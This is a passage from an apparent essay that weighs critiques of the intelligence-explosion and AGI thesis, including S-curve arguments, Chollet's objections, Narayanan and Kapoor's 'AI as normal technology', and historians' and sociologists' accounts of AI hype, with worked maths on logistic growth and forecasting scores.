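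Thorstad is less convincing about Bostrom's suggestions for how recalcitrance might stay low. One was that an AI could simply absorb more content, and Thorstad doubts that even the entire Library of Congress would suddenly produce a superintelligence. Training on enormous amounts of text did give AI systems a very wide range of abilities, though not suddenly. Bostrom also suggested that an AI might start improving itself quickly once its general reasoning became good enough. Thorstad objected that there was no evidence for this. METR's assessment of Anthropic now provides some, because it attributes most of the faster progress to AI, but one doubling of the pace is far from enough to show that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

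### Exponentials and S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis makes a more general argument against extrapolation. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he claims that all natural growth that looks exponential eventually turns out to follow an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The simplest S-curve is the logistic. For example,

*y*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × 2^−*t*)

starts at 1, roughly doubles each year at first, and levels off at a ceiling *K*. The table compares two such curves with pure doubling.

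| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 39 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 250 | 256 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 | 1,024 |

Someone whose measurements are accurate to within 10% can't tell the three curves apart in year 3. By year 6 the lowest has clearly bent, but the other two remain indistinguishable until about year 10. As a rule of thumb, a logistic curve that has reached a given percentage of its ceiling is about that percentage below its exponential. In year 4, for example, the lowest curve has reached 14% of its ceiling and is 13% below pure doubling.

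In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), Modis uses a similar figure to attack Kurzweil. He argues that the "knee", where growth starts to look explosive, comes no later than about 13% of the way up the S-curve, and he concludes elsewhere that only about tenfold growth remains after Kurzweil's knee. But an exponential has no knee, and where it seems to turn upwards depends on how one draws the axes. In year 4 of the example, the two S-curves look much alike, yet one has sevenfold growth left and the other more than 600-fold.

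The early data therefore don't justify confidence on either side. METR has seen no slowdown in time horizons, but a logistic curve falls a factor of two below an exponential only about halfway to its ceiling. An estimate as uncertain as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6 could easily miss a shortfall of that size. Even the trend over many models can't show where a distant ceiling lies.

Modis has also compared the exponential with events. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he says the exponential predicted "cosmic" milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which he thinks happened, while his S-curve puts the next one around 2033. In an earlier chapter, he calculated that the exponential implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. This is a good argument against the strongest version of Kurzweil's accelerating change. It is weaker against an intelligence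 explosion, which would start only once AI could do the research. The argument also depends on what Modis counts as a milestone.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves raised the same doubt about Kurzweil's extrapolations in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), writing that his laws of progress "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied a week later. According to *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that quotes both sides, he repeated his argument that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off, so that one S-curve follows another. He also compared his law to thermodynamics, which predicts the behaviour of a gas although nobody can predict the path of each particle. The comparison makes his law seem better founded than it is, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the statistics of its particles, but nobody has derived the pace of invention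 from the behaviour of inventors.

Allen and Greaves's main argument, which they called the complexity brake, was that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They thought this would slow the study of the brain, and that nobody could write the software for a singularity without a deep understanding of cognition. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) objects that the argument is too qualitative to support a date, because the singularity might still arrive by 2045 even if progress is slow and there is a lot left to do.

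Kurzweil answered that the brain's design must fit into the genome, which he put at only tens of millions of bytes. The brain's 100 trillion connections would then come mostly from repeating the same patterns. But a short description can produce something very hard to understand, such as chess, which people have studied for centuries although its rules fit on a page.

Since then, engineers have built AI systems that write software and prove theorems without first understanding human cognition, and they understand little of how those systems work internally. So Allen and Greaves seem to have been wrong that the science had to come first. Kurzweil had hoped to learn from the brain, but he also remarked that much of AI had progressed without insight into how brains perform similar tasks, and that remark proved more relevant. The complexity brake could still slow the work people want AI to do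 next, such as nuclear fusion and cancer research, which Allen and Greaves also mentioned. In those fields, scientists can't just train a system and see whether it works.

### Whether intelligence is the kind of thing that can explode

Thorstad lets his opponents treat intelligence as a quantity, but Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects that idea in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He complains that technical people picture intelligence as a single line running from small animals to geniuses, like loudness in decibels. In his view, there are many kinds of intelligence, so "smarter than humans" means nothing.

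CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* finds Kelly's arguments unconvincing, and his objection that intelligence has no single scale has a fairly simple answer. A comparison doesn't need a single scale if one side is ahead on all of them. An athlete who beats you in all ten events of a decathlon is better at the decathlon than you are, however the judges weight the events. Kelly's objection does work against calling a system smarter than humans when it is ahead in only some abilities, as today's AI systems are. To show that they must stay that way, he would need some reason why gains in one ability come at the expense of others, but training larger models on more text has generally improved many abilities together. The reply doesn't answer Kelly's other argument, that intelligence is only one factor in progress, because a machine that is better at every kind of thinking may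 still have to wait for an experiment.

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an elixir, enough of which would solve any problem. He defines it as the ability to find new means to reach a goal. A mind reaches goals through particular mechanisms and knowledge, and it gets the knowledge by testing explanations against the world, which nobody can do just by running an algorithm faster. This is a good corrective to stories in which a machine becomes able to do anything after a few hours of thought, but it doesn't rule out enormous improvements in the mechanisms and knowledge. Steam engines also depend on particular mechanisms, and engineers made them thousands of times more powerful by improving their parts.

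François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, developed the most ambitious version of this objection in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. People today solve problems that their ancestors couldn't, mainly because they have inherited books, mathematics and machines. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a similar distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

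Chollet also used a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem, to argue that general intelligence doesn't exist. The theorem says that no method beats random chance when one averages over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this trivial, and Yudkowsky's reply explains why it doesn't matter much. Laplace's rule of succession predicts the next flip of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the probability of heads as

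(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 2/3. The rule starts with no information about which way the coin is biased, but it can learn any bias. A person is more general still and would also notice a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails. Neither can beat chance on completely random flips, but the real world has many regularities, and some methods find far more of them than others.

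Chollet argued that if brainpower were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they mostly don't. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people tell us little about what a very different mind could do. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that doesn't show that humans can't. I find this reply persuasive about the limits of intelligence, but it gives no reason to think the next step up would be quick.

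They also disagree about whether a single machine could outdo a whole civilisation at designing AI. Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days, without human games, and surpassed everything people had learned about it over centuries. But the rules of Go are fixed, and a computer can play millions of games and score each one perfectly. Some parts of AI research are like this, such as making a program run faster, but deciding which question is worth asking is not. METR found models much weaker where the work needed judgment.

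Finally, Chollet argued that civilisation already improves itself, yet scientific progress has been roughly linear, as he had claimed in his 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming*. Yudkowsky answers that economic growth has been exponential, but he broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science. He blames human bureaucracies for its pace and doesn't expect a single machine to have the same trouble. He may be right, but in this reply he doesn't show that bureaucracy is the cause, and Thorstad's argument that good ideas get harder to find would explain the same facts.

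Language models partly support both views. They learned most of what they know from human writing, which fits Chollet's view that much of our intelligence lies outside our heads. But they learned it in months and without growing up in a body, so needing a human culture to learn from didn't slow them down very much.

Chollet's later work also makes his 2017 position harder to hold. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he created a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this. In a remark that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in 2025, Chollet called it the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible and said that failing it means a near-total inability to adapt to unfamiliar situations. But if some systems adapt to new problems better than others, intelligence isn't tied to one problem. It then makes sense to ask how far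 intelligence might increase, though Chollet can still deny that it would explode.

### Danger and upheaval without an explosion

*Against the singularity hypothesis* considers how far the critics' view of growth, if right, would weaken the fear that AI could destroy humanity or permanently take control from it. Some arguments for that danger don't depend on an intelligence explosion. Joseph Carlsmith's, for example, relies on more ordinary powers such as hacking, money and social influence.

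Thorstad thinks such arguments need more support. If AI improves slowly, rival projects have time to catch up and people have time to react, so a single system is less likely to take control. If it is also less powerful, their proponents have to explain how it could permanently disempower everyone, when even deliberately using every nuclear weapon probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe of that kind. He adds that a distant danger is less urgent, because people will know more later and safety methods designed for today's systems may not fit future ones.

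The last point assumes that without an explosion, dangerous systems would be a long way off, but ordinary engineering could produce them within a few years if current trends continue. Upheaval also doesn't require machines vastly more intelligent than people, since MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument rests on the number of AI systems doing research. In the corrected version of Naam's example, the machines stop improving at four times the ability of the team that began the work. That is far smaller than the gap between a person and a mouse, but companies could run many copies of such a machine.

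## The case that AI is a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be very large but to take decades. They argue that hospitals, courts and factories still have to find uses for AI and change how they work, no matter how many copies of an AI system a company can run.

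Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think people should treat it as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. The word has misled many readers. As they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), it doesn't mean that AI is mundane or that its effects are predictable. Most observers failed to foresee AI companions or the delusions that flattering chatbots can feed, while the AI election manipulation that many people expected didn't materialise. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that Narayanan has himself described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI, which sounds a lot like AGI. That is a fair objection to the word, but the thesis is mainly about how AI changes society and how fast, and it allows for AI far more advanced than today's.

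### From a model to a reorganised industry

Accounts of how technologies spread usually distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. For electricity, these were the discovery of the physical principles, the design of appliances and the gradual adoption of those appliances. Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, because people can learn to use a new tool long before their organisations and laws have changed to suit it. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* apply the resulting four stages to programming, roughly as follows:

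| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models that can write code | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same methods |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the last details of making a product work |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, and safety |
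| Adaptation | Software made for each person or team | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

A language model is not much use to a programmer until someone builds it into a tool that can open files and run tests. Programmers then have to learn to use it. Many began with "vibe coding", which means describing a program and accepting more or less whatever the AI writes. They found that this was a poor way to make software that customers rely on, and more careful methods followed. Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, that adaptation has hardly started even in programming. He speculated that much software development might move from software companies to the organisations that use the software. He expects such changes to take decades, just as factories took about forty years to reorganise around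 electricity.

Suppose the four stages take 2, 3, 5 and 20 years, 30 in total. If AI research becomes ten times as fast, the first stage shrinks from 2 years to 0.2, and the total is still more than 28 years. In practice the stages overlap, but the example shows why Narayanan and Kapoor worry less than others about the pace of research.

The argument depends on the later stages not speeding up as well. The original essay said that better models don't remove the manual work of building products. Social media recommendation systems, for example, can need around a million lines of code besides the model. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a long reply, says that AI now writes much of this kind of code, including about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This is a good objection, because it shows that progress in the first stage can shorten the second. But in the example above, cutting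 the second stage from three years to a few months would still leave more than 25 years. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether AI can speed up adaptation.

Narayanan thinks most of the work in software lies outside the part that AI speeds up. Besides writing code, programmers decide what to build, test it, fit it into customers' systems and answer for it when it fails. He estimates that writing code is perhaps a third of the work, so even if AI did it instantly, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. That limit lasts only as long as people have to do the rest. AI companies are trying to automate testing and planning too, so the limit is a better guide to what AI can do now than to the next ten years.

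Slow adoption may also slow invention. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. This is plausible for jobs where much of the knowledge is unwritten, but less so for mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check an AI system's answers without waiting for customers to try them.

### Benchmarks and useful work

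The bar exam tests a model's legal knowledge, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. So a benchmark can accurately measure one ability without measuring how well a system would do the job.

Benchmarks can also hide unreliability. Suppose an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence, is 70% accurate. It might always succeed on the same seven tasks in ten, so a firm can safely give it those seven. Or it might have a 70% chance on every task, so it gets the same task right five times in a row only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time. Narayanan's group found that none of the agent benchmarks it examined distinguished between these cases. The group measured consistency, how well agents handled small changes in their environment, whether they detected their own failures, and how much damage those failures did. Across models that three leading companies released over about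 two years, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

This is strong evidence that benchmark scores made agents look more useful than they were over those two years, but weaker evidence that the gap between scores and usefulness will last. Narayanan lists reliability among the barriers that won't be solved in the lab. But companies can work on reliability directly because, unlike a law or a hospital's routines, it is a property of the AI system itself.

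The guide also distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But the guide reports that use rose dramatically with GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to use a thinking model. This supports the claim that products matter as well as models. It also shows that a single product update can remove some barriers that have lasted a year, so each barrier needs its own estimate of how long it will last.

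### Limits outside the machine

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor restate the core of the thesis, which is that a long causal chain lies between AI's capabilities and its effects on society. Benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, so people have many chances to influence them. Many of the limits on AI's power also lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. New medical treatments need clinical trials that can involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems caused by not modernising it have become obvious. More intelligent AI wouldn't by itself make patients respond sooner or get a government agency to replace its equipment.

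In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people should ask about AI's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, rather than its intelligence. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors, mostly because they have better tools and knowledge rather than better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so improving it also increases what people can do. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI acting alone would be more intelligent than people who use AI.

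*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true almost by definition. If people get credit for whatever AI they use, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. Its best example is chess. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer alone, but by about 2013 the person added nothing to the team. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, where fast computation is decisive, but think few important tasks are like it. In many other tasks, they argue, people already perform close to the limit of what is possible, because the outcome is partly random.

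The reply gives predicting the shapes of proteins as a counterexample. It says people had got stuck at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. People were clearly far from the limit of what was possible. Although biologists with AlphaFold are more capable than biologists without it, the system makes the prediction. If people one day contribute as little to running companies as they do to AlphaFold's predictions, calling them more capable won't tell us whether they are in control.

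External limits also vary widely between settings. They are strong in medicine but weak inside an AI company, which needs agreement from few outsiders and can invent a model, build it into a tool and use the tool itself within weeks. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic concerns this unusual setting. The thesis therefore gives a better reason to doubt that the wider economy will change quickly than to doubt that AI will change quickly.

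The limits on diffusion also offer little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse rests on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on building up society's defences. They were responding to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026). Thompson agrees with them that AI will change jobs slowly, but thinks its dangers are abnormal because even its developers don't know what new risks will emerge. His two views are consistent because the arguments about jobs and safety have different premises.

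The original essay's argument about accidents depends on how institutions behave. It says that an AI system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it consequential decisions. The reply cites the race between AI companies and the American military's wide use of AI as evidence against this. Military use doesn't show that anyone skipped that step, but competition is a good reason to expect that some organisations will.

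### What would refute the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis strikes many readers as almost tautological, and they call it "a very weak claim". They are right if the thesis means only that AI has its effects through deployment, since nobody thinks that a superintelligence kept in a laboratory and never used would transform the economy.

They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. No benchmark score alone can therefore refute them. The thesis does rule out a large part of the economy reorganising within a few years of AI becoming able to do the work. If firms run mostly by AI took over accounting or insurance in five years, and customers and regulators accepted this, the claim that adaptation takes decades would be false for at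 least that industry. If this happened in many industries, the comparison with electricity would fail.

The guide calls the thesis as much a prescription as a prediction, which makes it harder to test. If people lost control of AI, defenders of the thesis could say that society had ignored the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, although they expect 2027 to look pretty much like 2025. They accept that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

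The original essay made two narrower predictions that are easier to test. One was that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has probability *q* and someone forecasts *p*, the expected score is

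(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Lower scores are better, and no forecast can average below *q*(1 − *q*). When *q* is 0.7, a perfect forecast averages 0.21 and a forecast of 0.6 averages 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor think good human teams are already about this close to the minimum, which would leave AI almost no room to do better.

But the minimum depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that half of these events really have a 95% chance and the other half a 45% chance. A forecaster who could tell them apart would score about 0.15, so the human teams would be much further from the minimum than they seemed. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that better data lowers the minimum, but answer that human teams could use the same data. The reply expresses doubt that anyone can tell from our present understanding how random the world is. The formula supports that doubt, because teams could score near 0.21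 whether the events all had the same chance or fell into two groups that the teams couldn't tell apart.

The reply calls the prediction nearly falsified, citing a Forecasting Research Institute projection that language models will match superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, by mid-2027. Matching them wouldn't refute a prediction that AI won't get meaningfully ahead, but a clear lead a year or two later would.

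The other prediction was that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The reply cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, and the essay had already set aside tests with little or nothing at stake. The reply also mentions suicides linked to chatbots. These are serious evidence that chatbots can contribute to terrible harm, but they don't compare AI with a trained human persuader.

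Even if all these predictions came true, AI might still be a break with the past. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with older technology, since a slow transformation can still be fundamentally different from earlier ones. It grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but it also considers the world fifty years from now, when machines might do any kind of thinking and most physical work. Their thesis offers little guidance about that world. Narayanan and Kapoor compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers.

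### Models as cultural and social technologies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, whose fields range from political science to psychology and statistics, more directly reject the idea of AI as a rival mind. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), they argue that large models are a new way for people to use information gathered by others. They class the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and an official's file condenses a person into a few categories. A language model condenses a vast amount of human writing into a form people can query. All of these lose detail but let people coordinate on a scale no individual could manage. On this view, it makes little sense to ask when a language model will become smarter than a person.

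The comparison explains well why models know so much without having lived in the world, but it fits the newest systems less well. Companies now also train models with reinforcement learning, so the models learn from more than what people have written. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a result that no one had already written down. Unlike books and prices, agents also carry out long series of actions.

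Even if AI is a social technology like markets and bureaucracies, it could still cause an upheaval. Markets and bureaucracies transformed societies, and they often produce results that none of the people in them wanted.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers who expect AGI to transform society treat it less as a technology than as a magic solvent for human institutions. They quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI "our Philosopher's Stone". Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that capability alone won't remove the barriers to diffusion. Both pairs put the burden on the other side to explain how a better model would get a court or a ministry to change.

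### Common ground and self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came out two weeks after "AI 2027", and people soon treated the two as opposite ends of the debate. Later in 2025 both groups published their points of agreement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

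The statement sets a limit on the thesis, which has none in its weakest version. It also makes much of the dispute about timing, because "AI 2027" predicts strong AGI within years and Narayanan and Kapoor don't. Some disagreement remains over what would happen once strong AGI arrived. Scott Alexander, who helped write "AI 2027", was surprised that the original essay hardly discussed recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because AI can't get past external bottlenecks by redesigning itself. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

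By July 2026 this qualification had moved from a footnote to the opening of Narayanan's keynote, where he said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 he and Kapoor had written that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving recursive self-improvement, but in the keynote he called it achievable in the lab. The change is partly a matter of definition, because Narayanan now distinguishes between a system that automatically tests small changes to its own design, which he considers little more than an old technique, and one that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He expects near-term self-improvement to help mostly with things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and thinks AI with humanlike creativity is still a very long way off.

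He also argued that self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are separate developments, and that none implies another. In his view, today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even without further improvement, and no single milestone would put everyone out of work. He is right that none of these developments guarantees another, but one can make another much more likely. An AI system that greatly speeds up AI research would also speed up work on reliability and creativity, unless those problems resist the extra effort.

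In the keynote, Narayanan described a test of his view about creativity. His group gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem from a paper that has been written but not yet published, so the agents can't look up the answer and people who have thought about the problem for months can judge their work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reported two such cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor list an August account of the work, titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

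Two cases are too few to measure how far AI is from doing research, and newer models might do better. Still, the result fits Narayanan's claim that AI is much stronger where a computer can check the answer. If agents began to pass this test regularly, that would undermine his claim about creativity and make the discontinuity he now considers possible more likely. His forecast for the rest of the economy could hold even then, because hospitals and courts would still have to adapt to those agents.

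## The case that claims about AI repeat an old story

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with earlier technologies. Other critics compare what people say about AI with what people said about those technologies, and find the same promises and fears. Schlott (2026) takes comfort from this in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, arguing that history is a useful guide to times that feel unprecedented and that technology has made lives better.

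Critics who call claims about AI an old story usually combine four arguments. They say that people mistake new technologies for important ones, that talk of a singularity has the form of a myth, that the story benefits the people who tell it, and that fear of new machines comes and goes. Evidence for one of these arguments often doesn't support another. For example, even if nobody had ever profited from the fear of AI, it could still fade as the fear of bicycles did.

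### Novelty and use

The historian David Edgerton objects to dividing the past into an age of steam, an age of electricity and an age of computers. Shapin explains in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology* that Edgerton's book *The Shock of the Old* attacks this "innovation-centric account" of technology. Edgerton looks instead at what people use, which is often old, cheap and hardly noticed. His publisher, Oxford University Press, gives the example of corrugated iron, which was light, durable and easy to work with, and became ubiquitous in poor countries but not in rich ones. Old technologies can also come back. Whaling revived in the twentieth century mainly to supply margarine makers, according to the London Review of Books' review of the book.

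Edgerton also distinguishes a technology's use from its importance, which depends on what people would have used without it. In the 1960s, the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that doing without railways would have cost the United States at most about 5% of its income in 1890, because boats and wagons could have carried much of the freight. The same test works for AI. Suppose an AI system drafts a report in an hour, and the job would take ten hours with pen and paper but only three with a word processor and a search engine. AI then saves two hours rather than nine, because the older tools had already saved seven.

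Counting users is a poor way to judge a technology that has its effects before it is widespread. No country has ever used a hydrogen bomb in war, but the weapon has shaped world politics for seventy years. A survey of offices wouldn't reveal whether AI was speeding up AI research, because that would happen inside a handful of companies. Edgerton's argument is a good reason to doubt people who announce a new age every few years, but it doesn't rule one out.

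Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, extended the complaint to critics of technology. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* credits him with coining "criti-hype", meaning criticism that depends on a company's hype and adds to it. For example, if a company tells investors that its advertising system is amazingly good at making people buy things, a critic who warns that the system controls minds has accepted the company's claim and presented it as a danger. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to predictions that AI will destroy humanity. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports that Vinsel also complained in 2024 that scholars who publicly criticize the harms of technology tend to study whatever is being hyped, even when hardly anyone uses it yet.

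*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel's (2026) remarks to a conference of historians in Wisconsin that November, describes adoption as a social process of spreading information and learning. Hype gets people to experiment. A few early adopters show others what is possible, and the others try the tool and keep it only if it works for them. Most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to use. Vinsel thinks people have adopted generative AI in exactly this way, and finds it boring.

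But Vinsel told the historians that they now *know* AI is useful for their research. Louis Hyman, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, had shown the same conference how he and Sam Backer use it for new work on subjects including slavery and popular culture. Hyman's colleague Angus Burgin discussed how it may affect the profession and its readers. If people trust their experience more than the hype, as Vinsel argues, then a tool they keep using for years probably helps them. The longer people use AI, the weaker his argument becomes as a reason to dismiss it.

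Vinsel's evidence also covers only adoption up to now. People adopted electric light in a fairly ordinary way, and electricity still transformed industry. He himself notes the complication that managers often force tools on their staff. The manager's experience then decides whether a tool spreads, and the manager may never have used it.

### Myth and apocalypse

A different group of scholars finds that the story of AI resembles a myth. In *The Digital Sublime* (2004), Vincent Mosco wrote about the internet, which enthusiasts had expected to bring the end of history, geography and politics. A myth, in his sense, is a story that lifts people out of ordinary life and gives them a sense of something greater, whether or not it is true. People had told similar stories about the telegraph, electricity and radio. Mosco argued that such technologies change society most once they become banal.

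In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the popular books of Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found in both a world divided between good and bad, a feeling of being trapped on the wrong side, and the hope of a new world whose inhabitants have purified bodies. In Kurzweil's and Moravec's books, the new body is a machine into which a person moves their mind.

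Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore studied how *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* wrote about AI from the 1950s to the early 1970s. They found that writers borrowed ideas from other fields to describe what computers did, and treated current shortcomings as problems researchers would soon solve. They also argue that controversy was essential to the myth of thinking machines, because debate between sceptics and believers over whether machines could think kept the possibility in front of the public. This argument is close to Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype.

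In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) describe a "robot god" story with two possible endings. In the ending they associate with Kurzweil, a machine with the right values brings limitless abundance. In the one they associate with Yudkowsky, the machine wipes everyone out. The science writer Philip Ball, the critic in Prospect, traces the second ending back to *Frankenstein* (1818), Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which factory-made workers rebel and exterminate humanity. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that scientists who speak earnestly of thinking machines are drawing on their audience's familiarity with science fiction.

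All this helps to explain why people find the singularity easy to imagine and exciting to talk about. They might believe in it even if it were false, so widespread belief is weak evidence for it. But stories sometimes anticipate real things. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, three decades before anyone built one. And if AI were about to transform the world, an accurate description would sound apocalyptic too.

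Critics of AI also tell stories of this kind. In *The AGI Inquisition*, Monroe (2026) likens believers in AGI to a church that punishes anyone who asks for evidence. He then describes an industry that ignores the limits of nature, predicts that the AI age will end one way or another, and asks, "What will we build from the ruins?" His essay has true believers, a reckoning and a new beginning. His claims about energy supplies still have to be checked against evidence about those supplies, since the shape of his story doesn't make them wrong.

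The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil's hope of escaping death very well, but it hardly fits METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models have been rising about twice as fast as before. That finding is a measurement, and it has no counterpart to religion's purified bodies or final judgement. Anyone who wants to reject it has to show that the measurement is flawed.

### Who benefits from the story

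Hanna and Bender mainly argue that AGI is a cover for abandoning the social contract. They first object that the term is vague. OpenAI's charter uses it for largely independent systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Mark Zuckerberg has said that he has no short definition. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a much more exact test, based on whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. In their view, such a vague term lets people promise that a program which predicts words will go on to cure diseases or solve climate change, so politicians can put off the hard work on homelessness or emissions. They add that promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a huge American plan for AI infrastructure, and a proposed ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI.

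Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. She says they needed a name that would tie together very different problems, appeal to a funder and distinguish their work from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. The name still covers systems as different as chess programs and face recognition. Her objection was stronger when each of those tasks needed its own program. Today a single model can translate a text, write software and describe a photograph, though predicting the shape of a protein still usually takes a specialised system.

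Ball directs the same suspicion at warnings. In September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Ball was dismayed that journalists assumed the people who make a technology must know best. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of men so brilliant that only they understand what they have made, and that calling AI terribly dangerous is another way of calling it powerful. In his view, both promises and warnings draw attention to the industry's imagined future and away from disinformation, displaced workers and concentrated power, which he considers the real dangers.

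Ball says that the real answer to people like Hubinger concerns how they frame their claims, not their numbers or probabilities. This is the weakest part of his argument. If Hubinger's estimate is about right, it matters enormously, whatever anyone's reasons for publishing it, and if it is a thousand times too high, someone needs to explain why. Ball could still be right that the warnings distract from present harms, because even a true warning can do that.

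One can work out roughly how much an interested party's warning should count. After hearing it,

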